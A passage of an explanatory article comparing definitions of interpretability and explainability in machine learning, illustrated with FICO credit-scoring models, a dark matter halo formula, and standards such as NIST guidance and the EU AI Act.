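# Interpretability and explainability in machine learning: definitions and the statistics of interpretable models

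## Models, errors and explanations: the basics

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a machine learning model turns its inputs into its outputs. Explainability is a closely related term, and neither word has an agreed definition. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, use the two interchangeably, while Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in distinguishing them. Rudin calls a model interpretable if a person can read the model's own form, as with a short scorecard or a small decision tree. The alternative is to add a post-hoc explanation to a black box. A black box is a model that people cannot follow from input to output, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. A post-hoc explanation is a description of the model's behaviour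 that a separate method produces after training.

Interpretability and explainability matter most where models affect people's health, liberty or money. Lending is a convenient example because lenders have scored applicants statistically for decades. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) traces the practice to work by Durand in 1941. Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of an applicant's characteristics into a probability, had become the industry's standard method by the 1990s and remains so in regulated retail lending.

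### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, an algorithm fits a model to past cases for which the right answer is known. The recorded characteristics of each case are its features, the answer is the target, and the cases together are the training sample. The goal is to predict the target for new cases, where only the features are known.

The running example is a public dataset from the American credit-scoring company FICO. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues describe it in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020). It covers 10,459 customers who asked for a home-equity credit line of between $5,000 and $150,000, with 23 features from credit-bureau records. The target is whether the customer was ever more than 90 days overdue within a 24-month period, and about 52% were. Bücker and colleagues trained their models on 7,844 of the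 customers and set the other 2,615 aside as test data, to stand in for new applicants.

Every model has a form, which its designer chooses, and fitted numbers, which the algorithm computes from the training sample. In a linear model, the form is a weighted sum of the features, and the fitted numbers are the weights, also called coefficients. Retraining on next year's customers would change the weights but not the form. In a decision tree, the algorithm also picks which features to test and in what order, so more of the model comes from the data.

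People who call a model interpretable are mostly describing its form, but how many numbers it contains and how precise they are also matter. A model in *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022), fitted to the FICO data, has 19 terms on eleven features, and most of its weights are given to seven decimal places. It is a plain sum, like a scorecard, but it would be tedious for a loan officer to calculate by hand.

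### Three models of loan default

A scorecard, or risk score, is a linear model that people can apply by "adding, subtracting, and multiplying a few small numbers" (*Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, 2016). In *FasterRisk* (2022), Liu, Zhong, Rudin and colleagues fitted several scorecards to the FICO data. They set a maximum number of lines and required each line to be worth a whole number of points from −5 to 5. An algorithm then chose the lines and their points. The table applies one of these cards, which has seven lines on five features, to a fictional applicant.

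| Line of the scorecard | Points | Applicant's value | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| External risk estimate of 70 or below | +2 | 74 | 0 |
| External risk estimate of 78 or below | +2 | 74 | +2 |
| Average age of accounts 60 months or below | +2 | 72 months | 0 |
| Share of accounts never delinquent 85% or below | +2 | 80% | +2 |
| Revolving balance 37% of credit limit or below | −2 | 55% | 0 |
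| Months since latest credit inquiry 0 or below | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Months since latest credit inquiry −8 or below (the code for a missing value) | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **6** |

Liu and colleagues supply a second table, which converts the total into a predicted probability of default. The lowest possible total, −4, corresponds to a probability of 8.0%, and the highest, 10, to one of 92.0%. The applicant's total of 6 corresponds to 74.0%. The conversion follows the logistic formula

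p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s + w₀)/m)),

where s is the total, w₀ is a fitted constant and m is a fitted scaling number. The published percentages correspond to w₀ = −3 and m of about 2.9, so every two points roughly double the odds of default.

A person with this card can reproduce any prediction and work out what would change it. If the applicant's revolving balance fell from 55% to 35% of the limit, the total would drop to 4 and the predicted probability to 58.6%. A reader can also spot oddities. For example, an applicant with a missing value for the latest inquiry gets +2 and −4, a net −2, and so is rated safer than an otherwise identical applicant with a recorded inquiry of any age. In the training sample of Bücker and colleagues, customers without a valid value did default less often (18%, against 54% of the rest), but a reader cannot learn why from the card. One of the five inputs, the external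 risk estimate, is also the output of another calculation that the card does not show. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes this estimate as a "consolidated version of risk markers".

A decision tree puts applicants through a series of yes-or-no tests, and all those who reach the same end point, or leaf, receive the same prediction. McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, fitted several small trees to the FICO data, including one with two levels of tests that most people could memorise. It classifies applicants whose accounts are on average more than 59.5 months old as good prospects if their external risk estimate is above 70.5. For applicants with younger accounts, the threshold is 78.5. It classifies everyone else as bad.

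The tree classifies the fictional applicant, whose accounts average 72 months and whose estimate is 74, as a good prospect, but the scorecard gives the same person a 74.0% chance of default. The tree does not use the late payments, high balance and recent inquiry that raised the score. Two models can both be easy to read and still give conflicting predictions for the same person, and reading them does not settle which prediction to believe.

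The remaining model is an ensemble, which combines the outputs of many trees. In a boosted ensemble, the algorithm adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier trees, and the final output is a weighted sum of the trees' outputs. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, trained ensembles of 200 trees with up to three levels each on several datasets, including FICO's. A three-level tree holds up to seven tests, so an ensemble could hold up to 1,400. A person could read any one tree but would learn little from it, since each later tree only corrects the sum of the earlier ones.

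Analysts therefore often accompany such a model with a post-hoc list of important features. Bücker and colleagues made one for a still larger boosted ensemble, of 10,000 trees, using permutation importance. In this method, the analyst shuffles one feature's values among the customers, which breaks its link with the target, and measures how much worse the model then predicts. They measured this by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter receives a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Shuffling the external risk estimate lowered the AUC from 0.75 to less than 0.72, the largest drop for any feature.

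The list shows which features the ensemble's accuracy depends on most, on average over all customers. It does not show whether a high value raises or lowers the predicted probability, where any thresholds lie, or what decided a particular applicant's case. A feature's rank also depends on the other features in the model. If two features carry much the same information, shuffling either one may reduce accuracy only slightly. Other post-hoc methods provide some of the missing information. Bücker and colleagues also plotted the ensemble's average output against the external risk estimate, which shows the direction of the effect. The curve changed direction near the extremes, where there are few customers, and they could not tell from the plot whether the ensemble had found a real pattern or fitted noise in the sample.

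### Error on the sample and error on new data

That doubt is about overfitting, which requires two definitions of error. Statisticians use the word "risk" for a property of a model, as distinct from an applicant's chance of default. The risk of a model is its expected error on new data from the same source as the training data. For a model h that predicts a category y from features x, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, define it as the probability of a wrong prediction on a randomly drawn case:

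R(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y].

No one can calculate this number exactly, because no one has access to every case the source could produce. The analyst can calculate the training error, which is the share of wrong predictions among the n cases of the training sample:

R̂(h) = (number of training cases with h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n.

If someone fixes a model before seeing the sample, its error on the sample equals its risk on average. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that this equality need not hold once the model depends on the sample, as every trained model does. The algorithm picked the model because it did well on those very cases, so the training error is usually too flattering. Overfitting is the size of the gap:

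overfitting = R(h) − R̂(h).

In practice analysts replace R(h) with the test error, the share of wrong predictions on cases that played no part in training.

Sun and colleagues compared two models on German Credit, another public set of loan records. Over ten random splits of the data, a 200-tree ensemble correctly classified an average of 96% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. A logistic regression with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero averaged 75% on both. The ensemble's overfitting was about 21 percentage points and the regression's about zero. Because their test accuracy was the same, the ensemble's higher training accuracy would not have helped a lender. The result also shows that a large gap between training and test accuracy does not by itself make a model worse than its rival.

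McTavish and colleagues report that the two-level tree on the FICO data had almost the same accuracy in training (70.8%) as on test data (70.7%). Predicting default for everyone would be right about 52% of the time. A tree this small has little capacity to fit chance patterns in the training data. The small gap does not show whether the tree's restricted form reduces its accuracy, because that depends on its approximation and estimation error.

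All of this assumes that new applicants resemble the old ones. Lenders have reason to doubt this, because they observe repayment only for people they lent to. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) includes an analysis of how restricting the data to these booked accounts changes the results.

### Surrogates, attributions and intervals

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex model's outputs, either over all inputs (a global surrogate) or near one input (a local surrogate). LIME, a widely used local method, samples inputs around the one being explained and fits a linear model with few features to the complex model's outputs for those samples.

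A feature attribution is a set of numbers, one per feature, that divides a single prediction among the features. Bücker and colleagues note that attributions from SHAP, another common method, add up to the model's output, unlike those from LIME. An analyst explaining a scorecard's prediction needs neither method and can compare the applicant's points on each feature with the average customer's. An ensemble's attributions come from a separate procedure with its own errors, so *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) treats an attribution as "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it".

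A confidence interval is a range computed by a method whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, commonly 95%. For an accuracy of 71% on 2,100 test cases, about a fifth of the FICO file, the usual 95% interval is roughly 69% to 73%.

### Following a model and drawing conclusions from it

The words "interpretable" and "explainable" conflate the question of whether a person can follow a model with the question of what that person may validly infer from it. Marcinkevičs and Vogt cite a similar pair of questions from Zachary Lipton, who associates interpretability with "How does the model work?" and explanation methods with "What else can the model tell me?" But both questions apply to a scorecard as much as to an ensemble.

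A reader can work out from the scorecard that if the applicant's revolving balance fell from 55% to 35% of the limit, the predicted probability of default would fall from 74.0% to 58.6%. But paying down the debt might not make this applicant any less likely to default, because the customers with low balances in the training data may have differed from the others in many ways. Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting their models causally.

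Bücker and colleagues describe a case where such a reading would mislead. Lenders often ask for a second debtor when the applicant's own credit is too weak, so loans with two debtors may default more often in the historical data. A model trained on those data would give an application a better score if the second debtor were removed, even though the lender would then have one fewer person to collect from. It would be wrong to infer that removing the debtor lowers the risk, even if the model were a single readable line.

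Inferences can fail even when they are not about causes. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* separates a feature's contribution to the fitted score from the information it provides about default. One measures this information by comparing the odds of default with and without the feature, given the rest of the applicant's credit record. A feature that largely repeats the rest of the record may contribute many points to the score but add little information about default.

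An analyst can also estimate a model's error rate without understanding how the model works. Nobody can follow an ensemble of 10,000 trees, but an analyst with data on 2,615 held-out customers can estimate its error rate and calculate a confidence interval.

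## What "interpretable" and "explainable" are taken to mean

Researchers often call a model interpretable without defining the word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) wrote that this could be because everyone agreed on an unwritten definition or because the term had no clear meaning. After reading the literature, Lipton favoured the second possibility. Authors have since proposed many conflicting definitions of "interpretable" and "explainable", and one author's "interpretable" is sometimes close to another's "explainable".

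### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton distinguishes transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from post-hoc interpretation, which extracts further information from a trained model without necessarily showing how the model works. Transparency can apply to the whole model, its individual parts or its training algorithm.

Lipton calls the property simulatability when it applies to the whole model. A person must be able to take an input and the model's fitted numbers and go through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time. The seven-line FICO scorecard meets this requirement easily. A decision tree with ten levels can hold 1,023 tests, but each applicant goes through only ten, so a person could follow one prediction without being able to take in the whole tree. A 200-tree ensemble with three levels per tree needs up to 600 tests per applicant, followed by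 a weighted sum of 200 outputs. What counts as a reasonable time is subjective. Lipton argues that the limits of human cognition keep this ambiguity to several orders of magnitude, but people could still disagree about whether a 50-line scorecard is simulatable.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The scorecard's line for a revolving balance of 37% or below meets this standard, but the external risk estimate does not, because the card omits the calculation behind it. Lipton notes that models with heavily engineered or anonymous features also fail. Lipton also warns against trusting decomposability blindly, since the weights of a linear model can look intuitive yet change with the analyst's choice of the other features.

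Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data no one has seen yet. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. The guarantee has little to do with readability, since it can hold for a linear model with 10,000 features, whose predictions no one would calculate by hand. The scorecard is easy to calculate by hand, but the proof does not cover it because its points must be whole numbers, which forces the algorithm to search among combinations.

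A model can meet one of these standards and fail another, so Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable. A large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Human decisions, such as a loan officer's, are likewise interpretable post hoc because people can give reasons for them, but they are not transparent because no one can trace the brain processes that led to them.

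### Definitions that cover almost any model

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain something to people or to put it in terms they can understand, a definition adapted from a dictionary entry for "interpret". Because the definition contains the word "explain", it cannot separate interpretability from explainability, and Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. The definition applies both to a scorecard and to an ensemble with a good post-hoc explanation. They also mention gradient boosted trees, the kind of ensemble that Bücker and colleagues treated as a black box, among the model classes that researchers have declared interpretable.

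Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness, meaning that someone cannot fully write down what they want from a system. A lender may want a fair model, for example, but have no formula that captures every kind of unfairness. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty that engineers can quantify and reason about, such as uncertainty in a missile's estimated position. Some systems, such as those that sort mail by postal code, need no explanation because their mistakes have no significant consequences and engineers understand the problem well.

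*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) explicitly equates interpretability with explainability. Following Biran and Cotton, it defines both as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. An explanation is one way to reach that understanding, and reading a simple model is another.

Miller's review of philosophy and psychology also defines "explanation" more narrowly than most machine learning papers do. An explanation answers a why-question, usually of the form "why this rather than that?" A rejected applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it, not a complete list of causes. Miller distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good without necessarily describing how anyone reached it. A lender could justify a refusal by pointing to an applicant's missed payments even if the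 model had never used them.

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) defines its subject as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data, so the aim is to understand the data rather than the model. Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a particular problem. An analyst can obtain it by restricting the model's form or by examining the model after training, and Murdoch and colleagues call both interpretability.

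In their framework, errors can enter in two places. Predictive accuracy measures how well the model captures the relationships in the data, and descriptive accuracy measures how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. A scorecard has high descriptive accuracy because the card is the model, but if it predicted default badly, a lender who understood it perfectly would still learn little about borrowers. An ensemble may predict well while its importance list describes it poorly.

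*Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) gives a still broader definition that includes any use of machine learning to produce human-understandable insights into data, a model or its output. Sorting the FICO customers into groups with similar credit records would qualify, even if no one had trained a model to predict default. Murdoch and colleagues admit that interpretability in its most general form is not substantially different from data science and applied statistics.

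*A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* bases its strict definition on mathematical logic, in which one theory interprets another if every theorem remains valid in translation. It defines interpretability as the capability of assigning meaning by a translation that preserves validity. Taken literally, this definition would exclude most surrogates. A small tree that matched an ensemble on 95% of applicants would not be a valid translation, because its output would differ from the ensemble's for the other 5%.

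### Rudin's line between designing and explaining

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes designing an interpretable model from explaining a black box, and argues for interpretable models where the stakes are high. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Rudin's definitions of "interpretable" and "explainable". A model is interpretable if its designer has constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the domain. For example, the designer might require that the predicted risk of default never falls as the number of missed payments rises. A model is explainable if, after it was trained, someone built a second model to explain it. On these definitions, "explainable" describes black boxes and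 doesn't imply any merit.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, express the design of an interpretable model as an optimisation problem:

minimise over f in F: (1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f).

Here F is the class of models considered, f is one of them, and zᵢ is the i-th of n training cases. The loss measures how badly f predicts each case. For the seven-line scorecard, the constraints were the limits on the number of lines and on the points. A designer could instead use a penalty that grows with every extra line, and C would then determine how much accuracy the designer will give up for a shorter card.

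The formula does not specify the penalty or the constraint, and Rudin and colleagues doubt that any single choice would suit every purpose. For tables of meaningful features, such as credit records, the constraints usually include sparsity, meaning that the model uses few features. Sparsity is not usually required for photographs, because a model that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. Rudin and colleagues therefore accept some neural networks as interpretable, such as those that compare parts of a new image with stored examples. The definition depends on whether the designer built the constraints into the model or someone described the model afterwards, although people often summarise Rudin's position as a preference for simple models over complex ones.

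Their definition of a black box covers secret models as well as complex ones. Their example of a secret model is COMPAS, a system that American courts use to predict reoffending and whose formula only its designers know. By the same reasoning, a seven-line scorecard that a bank refused to publish would be a black box, at least to the bank's customers.

Rudin directly disagrees with Murdoch and colleagues, who count an ensemble with a post-hoc importance list as an example of interpretability. Rudin thinks an interpretable model should replace such an ensemble. Rudin and colleagues complain that much of the literature confuses explainability with interpretability, which obscures the choice between them.

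### Networks that are already explainable

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are already explainable, however complex they are. They take their concept of explanation from the philosophy of science. In Hempel and Oppenheim's classic account, for example, explaining an event means deducing it from particular facts and at least one general law.

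Erasmus and colleagues apply this account to an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. To explain why the network put an image in a certain category, an analyst would list all the weights, the connections between the layers, the numerical values of the image and the rule that the network assigns an image to the most probable category. The result would follow from these by deduction. The list would be enormous, but its length would not make the deduction invalid. Erasmus and colleagues make similar arguments for three other philosophical accounts, which rely on statistical laws, causal processes and mechanisms.

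Erasmus and colleagues accept that complexity reduces understanding, which depends on the person as well as on the explanation. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of its input, h(x) = |x|. Someone who cares only about positive inputs can use the simpler explanation f(x) = x, which is exactly right in that range. LIME also restricts an explanation to a small range of inputs, but the linear model it fits there is usually only approximate.

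Erasmus and colleagues disagree with Miller that "interpretable" and "explainable" mean the same thing. Some philosophers would object to their starting point because they hold that an explanation succeeds only if its audience understands it. Erasmus and colleagues reply that understanding something requires an explanation, but people can also explain things they do not understand. They acknowledge that their view allows many unsatisfying explanations. That is reasonable in philosophy, but it makes "explainable" almost useless as a requirement, because any model would meet it as long as someone had the code and the weights.

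### Structure and domain knowledge

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) instead defines interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and explainability as the ability to connect that understanding to existing knowledge of the subject.

Newton's law of gravity illustrates the structural part. The law would be just as interpretable with a different gravitational constant, because its form would be the same. Gambhir and colleagues apply their definitions to both machine-learned models and traditional scientific formulas, because they think the two differ only in size.

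Their example of a model that is interpretable but not explained is the density profile of a dark matter halo. Halos are the large clumps of dark matter in which galaxies sit, and a profile gives the density at each distance from the centre. Cosmologists use simple formulas for this and often set the free parameters by fitting them to computer simulations. A well-known profile, due to Navarro, Frenk and White, is

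ρ(r) = ρₛ / [(r/rₛ)(1 + r/rₛ)²],

where r is the distance from the centre, and the two fitted numbers are a characteristic density ρₛ and a characteristic distance rₛ. Anyone with a calculator can apply the formula, and its behaviour is easy to describe. Close to the centre, doubling the distance roughly halves the density. Far outside rₛ, doubling the distance reduces the density to about an eighth. But according to Gambhir and colleagues, physicists cannot explain why profiles have this kind of shape, why the parameters take the values they do, or why the same pattern recurs across simulated halos.

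The scorecard's net −2 points for a missing inquiry value are a small example of this. In Gambhir and colleagues' terms, this part of the card is interpretable because a reader can calculate its effect, but unexplained because nothing on the card connects the rule to what lenders know about borrowers.

In their scheme, a model cannot be explainable without being interpretable, because a person must identify some component or behaviour of the model before connecting it to anything. Their hardest case is a neural network that imitates a physics simulation but runs faster. Its inner workings are opaque, but physicists can learn how it responds under different conditions and relate this to the physics of the original simulation. Gambhir and colleagues count that knowledge as partial interpretability. Their claim that explanation always requires interpretation is therefore partly a matter of definition,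 since they treat any behaviour that someone can explain as already interpreted.

They also rank common types of model by interpretability, but warn that the ranking is subjective. Formulas with few parameters come first, deep neural networks near the bottom, and proprietary models that users cannot inspect last. Ensembles of decision trees count as "somewhat interpretable".

### Which property implies the other

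Anyone who separates the two properties has to say how they are related. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a paper of October 2026 about a general framework for generating explanations, finds three positions in the literature:

- Interpretability is a prerequisite for explainability, and a model with transparent workings can explain its outputs by default. Zhong cites Lipton and Rudin, among others.
- Explainable models are interpretable by default, but some interpretable models do not yield valid explanations. Zhong cites Gilpin and colleagues (2018).
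- The words are interchangeable. Zhong cites Miller and two widely used surveys.

Zhong is only half right to describe the view of Gilpin and colleagues as a reversal of the one that Zhong attributes to Lipton and Rudin. If interpretability is a prerequisite for explainability, then every explainable model is interpretable, and Gilpin and colleagues hold this too. The disagreement is over whether a transparent model automatically explains its outputs. Gambhir and colleagues would say it does not, because of examples like the halo profile.

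Rudin does not fit well in any of the three groups. If a model is explainable because someone built a second model to explain it, then explainability neither requires interpretability nor follows from it. Researchers also disagree about who uses the words interchangeably. Zhong puts a 2020 survey by Arrieta and colleagues in that group, but Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, quote a passage from it as an example of a distinction between the terms.

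Saeed and Omlin quote three conflicting published distinctions between the two terms, then add their own. In their definition, explainability provides a target audience with insights that meet a need, and interpretability is the degree to which those insights make sense given what the audience knows. Zhong similarly defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make it understandable.

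Other authors distinguish the terms by scope or by audience. *Classifying XAI Methods to Resolve Conceptual Ambiguity* (2025) follows Dib, who uses "interpretability" for understanding a model's decision function as a whole and "explainability" for justifying individual predictions. The review also describes a convention in which explainability means accessible language for non-experts and interpretability is for technical users. Broniatowski reverses the audiences, with explanations for technical practitioners and interpretations for everyone else.

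Broniatowski and Gambhir and colleagues also use the two words in nearly opposite ways. Broniatowski calls an account of a model's mechanism an "explanation" and uses "interpretation" for relating that mechanism to knowledge from outside the model. Gambhir and colleagues switch the terms. The reversal is not exact, because Broniatowski is thinking of a user's goals and Gambhir and colleagues are thinking of scientific theory, but a reader who assumed that both texts used the same definitions would get many statements backwards.

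### Interpretability research on neural networks

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks also call their field interpretability. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's aim as explaining the behaviour of deep neural networks. Some researchers look for circuits, which are groups of components that together produce a particular behaviour. Others edit a network's weights to change something it has learned, or adjust its internal signals while it runs.

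These networks can have billions of weights, which makes them black boxes by Rudin's definition. Researchers mostly examine them after training rather than constraining their form beforehand, so Rudin would describe much of this work as explaining. Gambhir and colleagues call it interpretability, because it concerns structure. Under Broniatowski's definitions, it would be explanation, because it describes a mechanism. Progress in a company's interpretability research does not mean that its models are interpretable in the way a scorecard is.

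Orgad and colleagues note that most of the field's methods require direct access to a network's weights and internal signals, which outsiders do not have for many of the most capable systems. An outside researcher can therefore use these methods on a very complex open network but not on a much simpler one whose owner keeps it secret.

Orgad and colleagues also worry that the field produces findings that no one can use. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide decisions outside interpretability research. At a 2025 workshop on the subject, 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. Orgad and colleagues also cite a benchmark on which simpler techniques, such as changing a language model's instructions, often controlled the model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did.

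Gambhir and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who uses an AI system for diagnosis and needs to know whether it relies on clinically relevant features. A map of the pixels that activated the system does not show this without a connection to domain knowledge, which they call explainability.

### Standards and laws

In a report published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST IR 8367, April 2021), Broniatowski defines an explanation as a description of the mechanism that led to an output, and an interpretation as what the output means to a person who has to make a decision. If a warning light comes on in a car, the explanation might be that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

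Broniatowski gives the example of a logistic regression that recommends rejecting someone who wants to rent a flat. To explain this, an analyst could list the model's coefficients, enter the applicant's values and show that the result falls below the threshold. An interpretation would be that the applicant looks risky because they have no rental history, which also suggests what they could do about it. Rudin would regard the visible coefficients as part of what makes the model interpretable, whereas Broniatowski treats them as material for an explanation.

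The distinction comes from fuzzy-trace theory in psychology, which holds that people form both a precise representation of information and a simple "gist" of it, and prefer to base decisions on the gist. Psychologists have studied the theory for decades, but there is much less evidence that it applies to how people treat interpretations and explanations of models. Broniatowski describes the data on this as preliminary.

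NIST kept these meanings in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023. In the framework, explainability concerns how a system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the decision means for the user. The framework lists "explainable and interpretable" as a single characteristic of trustworthy AI, alongside others such as safety and privacy.

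The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) covers both interpretability and explainability, and relates methods to the objectives of different stakeholders. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. A short list of important features could meet this definition, but it would not be an explanation in NIST's sense because it doesn't describe a mechanism.

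The EU's AI Act uses the words "interpret" and "explanation" without defining interpretability or explainability. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them and that a deployer based on a high-risk system's output. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so both articles are relevant to lenders.

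"Interpret" in Article 13 is close to NIST's usage, because it concerns what the output means to someone who has to act on it. The use of "explanation" in Article 86 differs from NIST's, because a deployer could describe the system's role and the main elements of a decision without describing the model's mechanism. Zhong points out that the Act does not require the same kind of explanation for every AI output.

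Article 13 does not apply yet. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring and the Act's other listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, and its original start date of August 2, 2026 has passed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them are in the postponed part of the Act. If an applicant invoked Article 86 before December 2027, the lender would probably object that no lender's model counts as high-risk yet.

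Regulation B, an older American rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, hardly uses the disputed words. It requires a lender that refuses credit to disclose the principal reasons. The lender must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted by Broniatowski, so it cannot justify a refusal with factors that the model never used. A list of the most important factors across all customers would not suffice either, because it does not show why the lender refused this particular applicant.

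### Three models under four definitions

The table applies four of the definitions to the FICO scorecard, an ensemble of 10,000 trees with an importance list, and the halo profile. Gambhir and colleagues classified the halo profile themselves, and the other entries follow from the definitions.

| Definition | Seven-line scorecard | Ensemble with importance list | Halo profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton: transparency | Simulatable; decomposable except for the external risk estimate | Not simulatable; has a post-hoc interpretation | Simulatable and decomposable |
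| Rudin: constrained form | Interpretable | Black box | Interpretable |
| Gambhir and colleagues: structure and domain knowledge | Interpretable; partly explained | Somewhat interpretable; mostly unexplained | Interpretable; not explained |
| Broniatowski: mechanism and meaning | Explainable; interpretable if someone tells the user what the score means for the decision | The list does not explain any one output; its meaning depends on the user | Explainable; interpretable for a cosmologist |

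The disagreement about the halo profile is only about what "explain" means, since everyone can agree that the formula is known but its origin is unknown. Gambhir and colleagues conclude that the profile is unexplained, while under Broniatowski's definition an analyst can explain any output by showing the calculation. Erasmus and colleagues would call all three models explainable.

The entries for the ensemble depend on how it was explained. Rudin's definition of "explainable" requires a second model, and an importance list is not one, so the definition does not strictly cover this ensemble. It would if the analyst had fitted a small surrogate tree to the ensemble's outputs. Gambhir and colleagues rate tree ensembles as a type, and they probably did not have one with 10,000 trees in mind.

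Some entries would change with circumstances outside the model. If the lender kept the scorecard secret, Rudin and colleagues would call it a black box. A user who knows nothing about lending might not understand what a score of 6 means, even when told that it converts to a 74.0% probability of default. The card also omits the lender's policy, which determines whether that probability is high enough to refuse the loan.

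### Writing a requirement without the disputed words

A bank that asks a supplier for "an interpretable model" could receive any of the three kinds of product in the table, since each fits a published definition. According to Erasmus and colleagues, Krishnan considers the search for definitions misguided because the problems that opacity causes have other solutions. A buyer or regulator can avoid the need for a definition by describing what someone must be able to do.

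Orgad and colleagues recommend that researchers name a goal, an audience and a concrete action, and then test whether the action works. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest tasks that can serve as tests. In one, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. In another, the person must say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. For a lender, the requirements might read as follows, with the time limit as a placeholder:

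- Given the model and an applicant's record, a loan officer can calculate the predicted probability within five minutes without software.
- For each refusal, the lender tells the applicant which features raised the predicted risk most, in comparison with a stated reference customer. The lender can show that these features affected the model's output for that applicant.
- An outside auditor has access to the model's code, its fitted numbers and a description of how the lender trained it.
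- For each feature, a credit specialist records whether its effect agrees with what lenders know about default, and marks any effect that no one can account for.

Many people would call both the seven-line scorecard and the linear model with 19 terms and seven-decimal weights interpretable, but the scorecard should pass the loan officer's test and the linear model might fail it. No one could calculate the ensemble's output by hand in five minutes, but its owner could give an auditor full access.

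Even for a simple model, a requirement to name a single main reason has to specify the reference customer and what to do about ties. On the scorecard, the external risk estimate, the share of accounts never delinquent and the recent inquiry each add two points to the fictional applicant's total. If the reference customer scores zero on all three, the three are tied and the lender would have to choose one arbitrarily. If the reference customer also has a recent inquiry, the inquiry drops out of the comparison.

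A buyer may also leave out some requirements. The halo profile would fail an equivalent of the credit specialist's check, because no one can explain its shape. A cosmologist can skip that check when they only need to estimate the density, but not when they claim to have discovered why halos form as they do.

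## Deciding between an interpretable model and an explained black box

A bank that knows what its staff, applicants and auditors must be able to do with a model can meet those needs with an interpretable model or with an explained black box. Rudin's case for the interpretable model in high-stakes decisions rests partly on logic and partly on measurements of accuracy:

1. An explanation is a second model that reproduces most of a black box's behaviour.
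2. If a readable second model matched the black box on every input, people could use it instead and discard the black box.
3. A second model that is worth having alongside the black box must therefore differ from it on some inputs. In Rudin's words, "Explanations must be wrong."
4. People who rely on the explanation cannot tell when it is wrong, so they cannot fully trust the explanation or the black box.
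5. For most high-stakes problems, an analyst can build an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box.
6. The interpretable model is then the better choice, because people can read its actual calculations and lose no accuracy.

The restriction to high stakes matters because interpretable models take more work to build. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where a single error does little harm. Rudin contrasts these with the 2018 California wildfires, when Google showed air-quality ratings from a company's secret model. The model rated the air as good while other sources called it dangerous and people found ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong. Rudin thinks that in such cases the extra analyst and computer time costs less than a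 flawed model would, but admits that many organisations have no one trained to build an interpretable model.

### How much an explanation has to reproduce

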